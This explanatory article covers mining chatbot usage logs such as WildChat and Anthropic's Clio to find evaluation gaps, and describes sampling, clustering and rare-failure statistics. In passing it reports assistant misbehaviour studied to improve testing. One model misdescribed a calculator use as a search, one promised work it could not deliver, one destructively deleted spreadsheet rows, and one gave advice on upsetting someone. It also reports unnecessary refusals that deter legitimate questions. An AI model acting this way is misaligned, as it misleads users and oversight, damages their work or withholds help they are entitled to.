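# Mining real-world usage logs to discover uncovered evaluation categories

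## Why tests of language models miss what people use them for

Companies that run AI assistants keep records of users' messages and the assistants' replies. Since 2023, researchers inside and outside those companies have searched these records for tasks and failures that existing tests leave out.

Developers test a language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, with exam questions, coding problems and prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer. Someone has to think of each test, while users ask for whatever they need, so the tests can miss some of those uses. In *Clio*, a paper on how the AI company Anthropic studies conversations with its assistant Claude, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) write that tests before release cover only "issues we think to look for".

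Safety tests are narrow partly on purpose. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the usual suite as a mix of prompts that testers picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts show how a model behaves in situations that almost never arise, but they are a poorer guide to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, add that the suite may not cover all the uses in which a new model misbehaves. Writing more tests only partly solves this because, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out, whoever writes a new evaluation must already know which harm to measure.

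Tests of ability have a similar weakness. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that few benchmarks have a theoretical basis for their choice of tasks, or evidence that good scores go with good work outside the test. Fodor cites interviews with 19 analysts, academics and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions, most of whom doubted that the scores bore on real tasks. The sample is small. Fodor also disputes that benchmarks measure general ability at all, but the criticism of task selection does not depend on that broader claim.

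### The basic terms

A *usage log* is the stored record of real conversations between users and a deployed AI system, such as the ChatGPT conversations that users' settings allow OpenAI to study. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes MT-bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers in writing, roleplay, coding, mathematics and several other fields. An *evaluation category* is a task, harm or behaviour that a test suite measures separately, such as roleplay. *Coverage* is the extent to which a set of tests includes the situations and failures that occur in real use. A suite containing only coding problems covers a request to fix a bug but not a request to interpret a dream, which people do make to Claude.

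Suppose a developer's log holds 1,000,000 conversations. In 4,000 of them, or 0.4%, someone asks the assistant to check a letter to a landlord, and no existing test covers that request. An employee who read 1,000 conversations picked at random would find about four of these letters and probably wouldn't consider them significant.

Software can do the sorting instead. It starts from a *facet*, which is one attribute extracted from a conversation, such as its language or the task the user requested. For one of the 4,000, the task facet might read "check a letter asking a landlord to repair the boiler". An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The embedding of "review a tenant's complaint about a withheld deposit" is therefore near that of the boiler letter, and both are far from that of "fix an error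 in a Python script". A *cluster* is a group of conversations whose facet embeddings lie close together. The 4,000 letters may end up in one cluster or a few, where an analyst can see for the first time that they are one kind of use.

A *grader* is a model with fixed instructions for checking whether a response shows a given behaviour. For the letters, it might check whether the assistant stated a legal deadline without finding out which country the tenant lives in. The behaviour's *prevalence* is the share of responses that the grader marks as showing it. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking as their grader, with a separate prompt for each type of misbehaviour. They caution that these measurements may be imperfect even after validation.

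### Tasks, harms and behaviours

A search of the logs can turn up an untested task, an untested harm to people or an untested model behaviour. The landlord letter is an untested task because people want it done and no benchmark measures how well models do it. Real logs contain many other candidates. Anthropic's announcement of the *Clio* paper (2024) lists dream interpretation, disaster preparedness, crossword hints and soccer match analysis among the smaller clusters of Claude conversations. Someone still has to check whether a test already exists for any of these.

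An untested harm is harm to the user or someone else that no test covers. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models read ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether the assistant had contributed. In one, the assistant gave step-by-step advice to a user who wanted to make a girl cry. In another, it warned against asking for money, then polished a message pleading for a gift card, which in an intimate context is often part of a romance scam. Other harms are visible only across multiple conversations. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that produced search engine spam. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a test made of single conversations could hardly have caught the problem.

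An untested model behaviour is something the model does that no grader checks for, whether or not it causes harm. In the best-known example, "calculator hacking", OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking used its browser tool as a calculator and, according to OpenAI, presented the action as a search. A tester would probably not have thought to check for this in advance. In one of Sheahan's cases, an assistant promised to work in the background and deliver later, though it could not do so, and the user waited for hours.

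One conversation can include a task, a harm and a behaviour. A user in Sheahan's collection asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but didn't make clear whether to delete entire rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking and without a backup, and the user reported losing all the data. Writing macros is the task, the lost data is the harm, and acting destructively on an ambiguous request is the behaviour.

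It helps to distinguish the user's task, the model's behaviour and any resulting harm, because a log doesn't record them equally well. The task is in the user's message, so the record of it still holds when the developer replaces the model. The behaviour is in the reply, so a log of last year's assistant shows that assistant's faults, and finding a new model's faults requires generating new replies with it. The harm often comes after the conversation, when the user runs the code or posts the letter, and the log shows it only if the user comes back to complain.

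### From public datasets to developers' own logs

Researchers outside AI companies could begin doing this kind of work when academics started running free chatbots and publishing the conversations. Most of the public research still relies on two datasets of about a million conversations each.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Unique IP addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
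| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Models | 25, including GPT-4 and Claude | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English share of turns | 78% | 53% |
| User turns flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.08% | 6.05% |

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from a website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use and did not need to register. Almost half of the conversations are with one model, Vicuna-13B. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones for safety research.

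Zheng and colleagues also ran an early version of the procedure that companies now apply to private logs. They took the users' prompts from 100,000 English conversations, computed embeddings, sorted them into 20 clusters and had GPT-4 summarise the prompts nearest the centre of each. Most questions concerned coding and software. Some clusters consisted largely of prompts from one template, perhaps sent in bulk by a script, and the researchers warn that the results may not reflect the topics people really ask about. They then built a benchmark from the 200 most challenging prompts. Finding untested categories is a different aim, and a request to check a landlord letter would probably not be hard enough for this benchmark.

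For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts demos. Users agreed to data collection, then confirmed in a second window that their data might be published. The released data include each user's country, state and scrambled IP address, which lets researchers link conversations that probably come from the same person. The team held back another 14,743 conversations for WildBench, a benchmark of difficult tasks from real users.

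Neither dataset is a representative sample of the public. Zhao and colleagues suspect that people in information technology and readers of certain Reddit forums are overrepresented, and that anonymity attracted users who didn't want their conversations traced to them. When Tamkin and colleagues analyzed both datasets with Clio, they found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and more conversations in which people were testing the model's limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many conversations are also short. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that, in a sample of roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations, about 67% had two user turns or fewer and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

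Even a broad topic's measured share of usage depends on who defines the categories. Zhao and colleagues classified 6.7% of 1,000 sampled WildChat conversations as coding, counting only first turns in English. Tamkin and colleagues report a coding share of 15–25% across WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Claude's traffic.

*WildVis* (2024) gave researchers an interactive map of both datasets. In December 2024 Anthropic published Clio, which groups private conversations by topic and shows analysts descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. Its publication mattered beyond the tool itself because a developer was now reporting on a million conversations from its own product. Google followed in 2025 with two systems, Urania and Provably Private Insights, that put a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about any one person. OpenAI's 2026 work shifted the focus from what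 people ask to how the model behaves. Sheahan searched past conversations for unknown failures, and Williams and colleagues had unreleased models answer past conversations to see what would go wrong.

Academics still use WildChat. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses 100,000 of its English conversations, excluding those the dataset labels as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. A later edition, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of that edition, and analyses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid what looks like non-conversational traffic.

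### Who can do this work

Tests of language models miss what people use them for mostly because only developers hold the full usage logs. Developers also have reasons not to study the logs or share what they find. Tamkin and colleagues point out that users confide sensitive information, that reading distressing material would strain employees, that sharing findings could tell competitors about a developer's customers, and that no team could read the millions of messages sent each day.

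The usage data developers publish covers only part of their traffic. The Clio paper's usage results leave out business customers. The main experiments of Williams and colleagues exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from programs that call the model directly, temporary chats and any conversation with a file attached, such as one where a tenant uploads a landlord's letter instead of pasting in the text.

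Outsiders have public datasets and whatever the companies release, which tends to be coarse. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), OpenAI's Signals series classifies a monthly sample of one million messages from adults on consumer plans, and in September 2026 it classified 21.4% of them as writing. That figure doesn't show how many messages involved a specific task, such as writing a letter to a landlord. Outsiders also can't settle disagreements between releases. Signals classified 18.3% of messages as information seeking in June 2025, while an earlier paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers reported 24% for about the same time. Both used the same classifier prompts but sampled messages differently, and only someone with the logs could find out how much of the gap the sampling explains.

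Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that published analyses often answer the company's questions rather than the researcher's. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups aggregate results, but not the conversations themselves, to analyse independently.

Public data can partly substitute for private logs. Sheahan and Carroll found the WildChat dataset informative about ordinary conversational failures in recent OpenAI models, but much less informative about failures in agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps. Few people in the dataset were doing such work in 2023.

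Whoever has the data, the work goes through roughly these steps:

1. Choose which conversations to analyse.
2. Group them by what they are about.
3. Keep private information out of anything that analysts or the public will see.
4. Search the conversations for harms and model misbehaviour.
5. Compare the findings with what existing benchmarks test.
6. Write a test for what they miss, and check that the test works.
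7. Replay past conversations with a new model before its release.

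## Choosing which conversations to analyse

A usage log is usually too large to analyse whole, so analysts have to choose which product and dates the conversations will come from, and whether to sample at random or select a topic. They also have to choose whether to count conversations, users or turns (a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply). Any of these choices can exclude an evaluation category before the analysis begins.

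### Product and period

A task can become less common in one product because people have started doing it in another. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, its chat site, had fallen from 24% of conversations to 19% by February 2026. The share fell partly because coding had moved to the company's API, which other programs use to call the model. The coding agent Claude Code now accounts for a large share of API traffic. An analyst who sampled only the chat site could have wrongly concluded that people were losing interest in coding.

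Use also changes from month to month. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in Microsoft's Bing Copilot to 49.2% between April and September 2024, while text generation nearly doubled to 11.6%. Existing users barely changed their habits, and most of the shift came from new users who wanted different things. Something similar seems to have happened with Claude. The trade site PPC Land, reporting on the March figures, says personal use rose from 35% to 42% and attributes the rise to more casual users signing up, at a time when Super Bowl advertising was bringing in many new users. A sample from before the advertising would include few of them.

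Very large swings in conversation topics are somewhat suspect. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing often made up a third to a half of Australian WildChat conversations in 2023 and early 2024, and that conversational and personal topics became far more prominent in 2025. Australians' use may have changed that much, but the later months of WildChat also contain the automated traffic that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded, which may account for some of the swing.

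Choosing dates therefore means choosing between a long window and a recent one. A long window takes in seasonal uses. If tenants mostly write complaints about boilers in winter, a sample from one week in July will contain few of them. Tamkin and colleagues drew their million conversations on general Claude use from 17 to 24 October 2024, which leaves out any use confined to another season. Williams and colleagues used longer windows for most models, such as 7 August to 11 November 2025 for GPT-5, and later suspected that the most recent traffic would have given better predictions. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The long window still looks safer for finding untested tasks, because the aim is to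 see as many kinds of use as possible.

### Conversations, turns or users

Sampling turns instead of conversations gives more weight to topics with long conversations. Suppose a log holds nine one-turn translation requests and one 41-turn roleplay. Roleplay is 10% of the conversations but 82% of the turns. In the Australian data, translation conversations average 1.35 turns, while topics that need repeated clarification run longer, so an analyst who samples turns will see a smaller share of translation than one who samples conversations.

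To compare languages, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's replies and kept one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be selected. To describe general use, they sampled conversations directly, so percentages from the two analyses are not strictly comparable. Williams and colleagues sampled individual user turns, which suits their aim of estimating how often a reply goes wrong. Coding tasks are also harder to count because Claude Code splits one job into many small API calls and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task.

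Counting conversations also gives heavy users more weight. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* drew two samples from Copilot. One had about 1,000 conversations a day, and the other had the full histories of about 250 users for each number of active days, from one up to fifty or more. In these histories, occasional users wanted different things from frequent users. Travel made up 3.2% of conversations among people active on ten days or fewer, and about 1.2% among those active on 26 or more.

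Counting users also helps check any new cluster. If 4,000 landlord letters come from 3,900 people, they are a real use of the product, but if they all come from one account, they were probably generated by a letting agent's script.

### What studies leave out

Published studies also exclude some conversations, usually for contractual, privacy or engineering reasons. The exclusions below come from the usage results in the Clio paper and the main experiments in OpenAI's 2026 study.

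| Left out | Study | A category that could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Business accounts | Tamkin and colleagues; Williams and colleagues | Work on a company's own material, such as a housing association's replies to tenants |
| API traffic | Tamkin and colleagues; Williams and colleagues | Uses inside other products, such as a tenants' advice app |
| Customers with "zero retention" agreements | Tamkin and colleagues | Work that an organisation considers too confidential to store |
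| Temporary chats | Williams and colleagues | Subjects that people want no record of |
| Users who do not allow their data to be used for model improvement | Williams and colleagues | Uses common among people who guard their privacy |
| Conversations with file attachments | Williams and colleagues | Reading a tenancy agreement or a scanned bill |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Williams and colleagues | Long programming jobs |

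Companies do look at some of this traffic elsewhere. Anthropic runs Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, but only authorised staff see the results. Williams and colleagues studied Codex separately, using about 120,000 jobs by OpenAI's own employees, who aren't typical customers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT Enterprise, with one sample covering more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. It found a broad range of office work, including writing, technical work, communication and information synthesis. These labels show roughly what kind of work the consumer studies miss, but they are too broad for an evaluator to write a test from.

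Exclusions that depend on users' privacy choices distort the sample most, because people tend to make those choices based on the subject they are discussing. Suppose 4% of all conversations concern a stigmatised illness, and people hold 60% of those as temporary chats, compared with 10% of their other conversations. Once the developer removes temporary chats, the illness accounts for only 1.8% of the remaining conversations. A larger sample would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

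Asking for consent can also change what people write. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, argue that WildChat's users may have behaved differently because they knew others would read their conversations. The researchers instead paid 300 people to request their own ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. Health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%) were the most common topics in the donated conversations, which averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 for a group of persistent WildChat users.

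Being observed may not have caused that gap, because people probably have longer conversations in a personal account than in a demo on a public website anyway. Donation reduces one bias but introduces others, because each donor had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, lived in the United States or one of four European countries, and was willing to hand over their history.

Some people are missing from usage logs because few people in their country use the product. Anthropic's Economic Index reports that Nigeria used Claude 0.2 times as much as its population would predict, India 0.27 times and Singapore 4.6 times. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that personal use dominated in all four countries and that coursework was about as common as work. According to the study, English-first tests that treat emotional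 support and task completion as separate domains will miss the typical conversation there. For example, a suite that tests comforting people and drafting letters separately doesn't cover a frightened tenant who needs both at once.

### Why logs favour present uses

Even a log with no exclusions would record only what people chose to ask of the assistant they had at the time.

People stop asking an assistant for help with tasks it fails at, so the worse it is at a task, the rarer that task may become in the log. For example, a tenant who receives advice based on the wrong country's law will probably take the next letter to a housing charity, and the log will contain one bad answer instead of perhaps ten. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* offers some indirect support, since it found that Copilot users reduced the number of different tasks and subjects they brought to it by roughly 10–30% over time. The study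 did not establish that failures caused this narrowing, and in WildChat all but the most active users became more varied over time. Still, an analyst has reason to take a small cluster seriously if many of its conversations end in complaints.

Refusals change what people ask. Someone whose request is refused may recast it as fiction, break it into harmless-looking pieces or take it to another company's model. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio could miss misuse spread across several requests to different models. Refusals also discourage people with good reasons for asking. A nurse who is refused an answer about a lethal dose may never ask again. If others do the same, the developer sees few such questions and little need to test for unnecessary refusals.

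The product limits what people can ask. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Earlier Claude logs could not have shown how customers' use of this ability would go wrong, so Anthropic ran Clio on conversations involving it after the launch. Products also influence what people ask by making suggestions. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. Some of the apparent demand in a recent log therefore comes from the assistant's suggestions.

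Finally, hardly anyone asks for work that no system can do, so logs contain few examples of it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that expressive use, in which people talk without seeking information or a finished piece of work, grew to roughly a fifth of conversations in each of the four countries it covers. Earlier information tools could not support this kind of use, so a search engine's log from 2015 would have given nobody a reason to test how well a machine responds to grief.

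This limits the method for models that surpass their users. Suppose a new model can find flaws in banking software that no human expert would notice. Its predecessor's log contains no serious requests for that work, so an analyst won't learn from it that the ability needs testing. After release, most users will go on asking for things they already know they want. When someone does ask for more, they may not recognise a wrong answer, in which case they won't complain and the log will contain no sign of the failure. Some people test a model's limits out of curiosity, but they too can only try what they can imagine. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. Tests for such abilities have to start from what the model might be able to do, whether or not anyone has asked for it.

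### How the datasets differ

Comparing several datasets helps to show which categories depend on one product's users. Coding is common in Claude's traffic, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but it may not be a universal use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the four-country study, found that programming was a relatively small share of ChatGPT use. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Coding may be common in the other three datasets only because all three attracted technical people.

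The image-prompt requests that Clio found in WildChat were for Midjourney, an image generator, so a developer who relied on WildChat alone might write a test for Midjourney prompts even though few of its own customers need them. The boundary-testing in LMSYS-Chat-1M included a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content, and a developer who relied on that dataset would probably overestimate how often ordinary people ask for such content.

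*Adopt ≠ Adapt* compared WildChat with Copilot, a mainstream product, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In the mix of tasks, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot's least active users and 0.26 from its most active. In the mix of subjects, it was 0.28 and 0.19. WildChat remains a fair guide to ordinary conversational failures, but a search of it will find plenty of programming and fiction and may miss what occasional users want. Travel, for instance, accounts for only 0.6% of conversations among WildChat's less active users. A cluster that appears in two dissimilar datasets is a stronger candidate for a new test than one that appears in a single dataset. Before creating a test from a single-dataset cluster, the analyst should find out who was using the site.

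### Rare failures

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations and an analyst draws *n* of them at random. Each draw misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, and the behaviour stays hidden only if all *n* draws miss it. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

For *p* = 0.003% and *n* = 100,000, the analyst expects three cases and has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one. Sheahan and Carroll give this as the detection limit for their WildChat sample. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the expected number of cases in a sample of 1 million is 0.1, and the chance of drawing at least one is about 9.5%. The analyst would need about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%.

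The formula assumes independent draws from the whole log. If the analyst samples only one week, or the complete histories of a few users, the real chance of finding a failure can be much lower when it is concentrated in other weeks or among other users.

A single case is also easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. To meet that standard with about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour needs a prevalence of about 0.0029%, which gives 20 expected cases. Their sample was seven times the size of Sheahan and Carroll's, but the detection limit is almost the same because the standard is stricter. In a system like Clio, which discards small clusters to protect privacy,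 the minimum cluster size can raise the detection limit further.

When a random sample would have to be impractically large, an analyst can first select conversations that are likely to be relevant. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and ran Clio on those that did. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. A narrower question about disinformation might have missed much of this activity.

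A targeted sample doesn't directly give a behaviour's prevalence, because the analyst has deliberately filled it with likely cases. Stratified sampling corrects for this, and Williams and colleagues suggest it as a way for future versions of their method to estimate very rare failures. The analyst divides the log into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. The estimate then weights each stratum by its true share of the log:

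**estimated prevalence = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the log × behaviour's share of that stratum's sample)**

Suppose a log holds 100 million conversations and a failure occurs once in every 10 million. A classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories, flags 1% of the conversations as risky. The analyst can examine 1 million conversations and divides them equally between the flagged and unflagged groups.

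| | Flagged as risky | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 |
| Conversations with the failure | 8 | 2 |
| Conversations sampled | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected cases in the sample | 4 | 0.01 |
| Conversations that each sampled one represents | 2 | 198 |

The chance of catching at least one case rises from 9.5% to more than 99%. Four cases in a million would give an estimate 40 times too high if they were left unweighted. Weighting makes them represent eight conversations in 100 million, close to the true ten. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but in about one sample in a hundred, one of the two unflagged cases will turn up, count as 198 conversations and push the estimate to roughly 20 times the true rate.

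The gain from selecting conversations with a classifier depends on the classifier. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in one cluster of unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes. A classifier built around known risks may miss a failure that nobody has thought of, so it makes sense to keep a good part of the sample random.

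Reweighting can't restore people or uses that are absent from the log. If the developer has removed every temporary chat, there are none left to reweight. Where a group is present but small, weights help only if its members in the log resemble those outside it. For example, Anthropic finds that countries with low adoption tend to use Claude more for coding, so counting each Nigerian conversation five times to match Nigeria's share of the population could mostly add programming questions. Nigerians who haven't tried Claude yet may want something else, as Copilot's newcomers did.

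## Grouping conversations by what they are about

After choosing a sample, analysts use software to group the conversations. Anthropic's Clio is a good example to follow step by step because Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts and most of its settings.

### How Clio builds its clusters

Clio starts by extracting facets of each conversation. A short program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a language model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model. The prompt requires an answer of at most two sentences, in English whatever the language of the conversation, with no names or other proper nouns. It also requires specific descriptions of harmful requests, because a summary like "the user asked about chemistry" would hide what a safety team most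 needs to find.

One WildChat user wrote "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". Clio summarised this as a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model. The summary drops the broken grammar, so the conversation can be grouped with others about the same problem. An evaluator who wants to know how well models handle broken grammar would need a different facet, such as the user's prompting style.

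Clio then embeds one of the written facets with a public model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768-dimensional embeddings. The other facets don't affect the grouping, but they stay attached to the conversation, so an analyst can later see, for example, which languages are common in a cluster.

An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters, where the analyst chooses *k*. It looks for the grouping that makes this total as small as possible:

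**total = sum over clusters *j* = 1 to *k* of (sum over conversations *x* in cluster *j* of ‖*x* − μⱼ‖²)**

Here *x* is the embedding of one conversation's summary, and μⱼ is the centre of cluster *j*, the average of all its embeddings. The expression ‖*x* − μⱼ‖² is the squared distance between them, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. A small total over all conversations means that they lie close to the centres of their clusters.

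The algorithm starts with *k* centres, usually chosen at random. It assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. No step can raise the total, so the algorithm always stops, but it may not find the best grouping. Different starting centres can therefore produce different clusters.

The objective also favours splitting large groups over separating small ones. Splitting a cluster into parts of sizes *a* and *b*, whose averages are a distance *d* apart, lowers the total by *ab*/(*a* + *b*) × *d*². Suppose 4,000 landlord letters share a cluster with 16,000 other formal letters, and the two averages are 0.5 apart. Separating them would lower the total by 800. Splitting 100,000 coding requests into equal halves whose averages are only 0.2 apart would lower it by 1,000. If *k* allows just one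 more cluster, minimising the total would split the coding requests, even though the halves hardly differ, and leave the landlord letters mixed with the other formal letters.

Raising *k* can reveal them. Tamkin and colleagues adjust *k* to the size of the dataset and sometimes use many thousands of clusters. They keep the exact values secret because someone running a network of accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

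The clusters have no names at this point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from each cluster, along with the 50 summaries from other clusters that are nearest to its centre. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. The outside examples keep the title from being too general. A model given only landlord letters might call the cluster "Help with formal letters". If the outside examples include job applications and complaints to airlines, that title fits them too, so the model has to write a more specific one, such as "Check tenants' letters to landlords".

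Thousands of titles are still too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy:

1. It embeds the titles and descriptions and uses k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, because the full list may be too long for Claude to read at once.
2. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, after also reading about the nearest clusters outside it.
3. Claude merges proposals from different neighbourhoods that mean the same thing.
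4. Claude assigns each cluster to one broader category. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time, in case their order affects the choice.
5. Claude renames each category to fit the clusters it ended up with.

Clio repeats these steps for each level, reducing the number of clusters by a constant ratio. With *L* levels, the ratio is (number at the top / number at the bottom) raised to the power 1/(*L* − 1). Going from 1,000 clusters to 10 over three levels gives a ratio of 0.1, so the middle level has about 100.

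Analysts can browse the clusters as a tree or a two-dimensional map, and colour them by another facet. In a video interview about the system, Tamkin and colleagues described looking for clusters with high refusal rates and picking out those where Claude had been wrong to refuse. Anthropic then hired people to write new training examples on those topics, so it did not have to train on the conversations themselves.

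### The question decides what can be found

Clio can only group conversations by what the facet question is about. Suppose a tenant pastes in a letter about a broken boiler, and the assistant adds a legal deadline without asking which country the tenant lives in. Different facet questions could put this conversation in different groups.

| Question | Likely answer | Conversations grouped with it | Category an evaluator might notice |
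|---|---|---|---|
| What is the topic? | Repairs to a rented home | Deposits, rent rises, noisy neighbours | Housing |
| What task is the user requesting? | Checking a draft letter to a landlord | Other draft letters and complaints | Checking a draft |
| What went wrong? | The assistant gave a legal deadline without knowing the country | Tax and visa advice that assumed a country | Failing to ask for a missing fact |

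Clustering by topic would scatter the failure in the last row across housing, tax and immigration, and it might be too rare in each to notice. Asking a model what went wrong in each conversation would group the cases together, but only if the model detects the mistake. The facets Tamkin and colleagues list cover the user's request, the task, the language and a safety concern score from 1 to 5, but not ordinary mistakes, so an evaluator looking for those would have to add a facet.

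Fixed categories can hide uses in a similar way. The four-country study *How People Use ChatGPT* sorted 202,590 donated conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics and also clustered each country's conversations separately. The clusters revealed Urdu–English translation in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil, all of which OpenAI's scheme puts into generic categories. Its "practical guidance" group, for instance, combines questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice, which an evaluator would want to test differently.

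### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand, then tested the whole system on synthetic conversations whose categories they already knew.

| What they checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries match the conversation | 200 conversations | 96% |
| Cluster titles match the contents | 183 clusters | 99% for ordinary conversations, 96% for those flagged as potentially harmful |
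| Conversations belong in their cluster | 5,904 assignments | 97% on average |
| Higher-level titles match the contents | 183 higher-level clusters | 97% |
| Ordinary synthetic conversations reach the right category | 19,476 conversations, 20 categories | 94% |
| Concerning synthetic conversations reach the right category | 19,488 conversations, 18 categories | 84% |

For the synthetic test, the researchers wrote broad categories such as "financial planning and investment". Claude divided these into narrower subjects, wrote user messages on each in varied lengths, tones and languages, and continued the conversations as an assistant. Random guessing among 20 categories would be right 5% of the time. Claude's reluctance to write or describe concerning material may partly explain the lower score on it. Some of the categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific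 health practices.

Accuracy varied little across the 15 languages, ranging from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, and it was about 94% in both Hindi and Arabic. This is encouraging for finding uses that English-language tests miss. However, Claude wrote the conversations, and real users write in dialect, misspell words and switch languages mid-sentence, which could make their conversations harder to summarise.

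The 94% figure is weaker evidence that Clio can find unknown categories, mainly because the researchers gave it the 20 correct headings for the last step. Clio formed its small clusters without help, then sorted them under those headings, which an analyst looking for an untested use would not have.

The planted categories were also broad and common, averaging nearly 1,000 conversations each. If landlord letters made up 0.4% of that dataset, there would be about 78 of them. Clio could put all 78 in a vague cluster called "Help with legal documents", sort that cluster under a correct heading for legal questions, and get a perfect score without showing the analyst that anyone was writing to landlords.

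Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without giving it the headings, which is closer to real use, but judged the results only by inspection. Most of the groups made sense. For example, software questions mostly ended up under software development. But a significant share of the geopolitics questions ended up in a group called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where people would be unlikely to look for them.

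A harder test would hide a few small categories in a large set of real conversations and ask analysts who don't know about them to report any unfamiliar uses. Even that would show only that Clio can recover categories someone thought to plant. Its discoveries in real traffic, such as the spam network, are better evidence that it can find things nobody was looking for, but they don't show how much it misses.

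### Cost and open versions

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Extracting one facet accounts for $45.00 of this, because the model has to read every conversation. Labelling the clusters costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs $0.06.

The labelling estimate looks too low. It allows about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input for each of 1,000 clusters, but the model reads 100 summaries per cluster, or 10,000 tokens at the paper's assumed length of 100 tokens each. Correcting this raises the total to about $76. Asking about topic, task and failure separately would cost about $135 for the extraction alone, so a developer can easily afford to try several questions.

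Researchers outside Anthropic can run similar software on public datasets. *Kura* is an open-source library inspired by Clio, and the tutorial *Using Language Models to make sense of Chat Data* builds a simplified version in Python. *Show HN* (Phylliida, 2025) announced an open replication that runs on a user's own computer, along with its output for about 400,000 conversations, produced with the small model Qwen 3 8B. Anthropic's accuracy figures don't apply to these versions, because a different model may write worse summaries and users must choose *k* themselves.

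### Errors in the clusters

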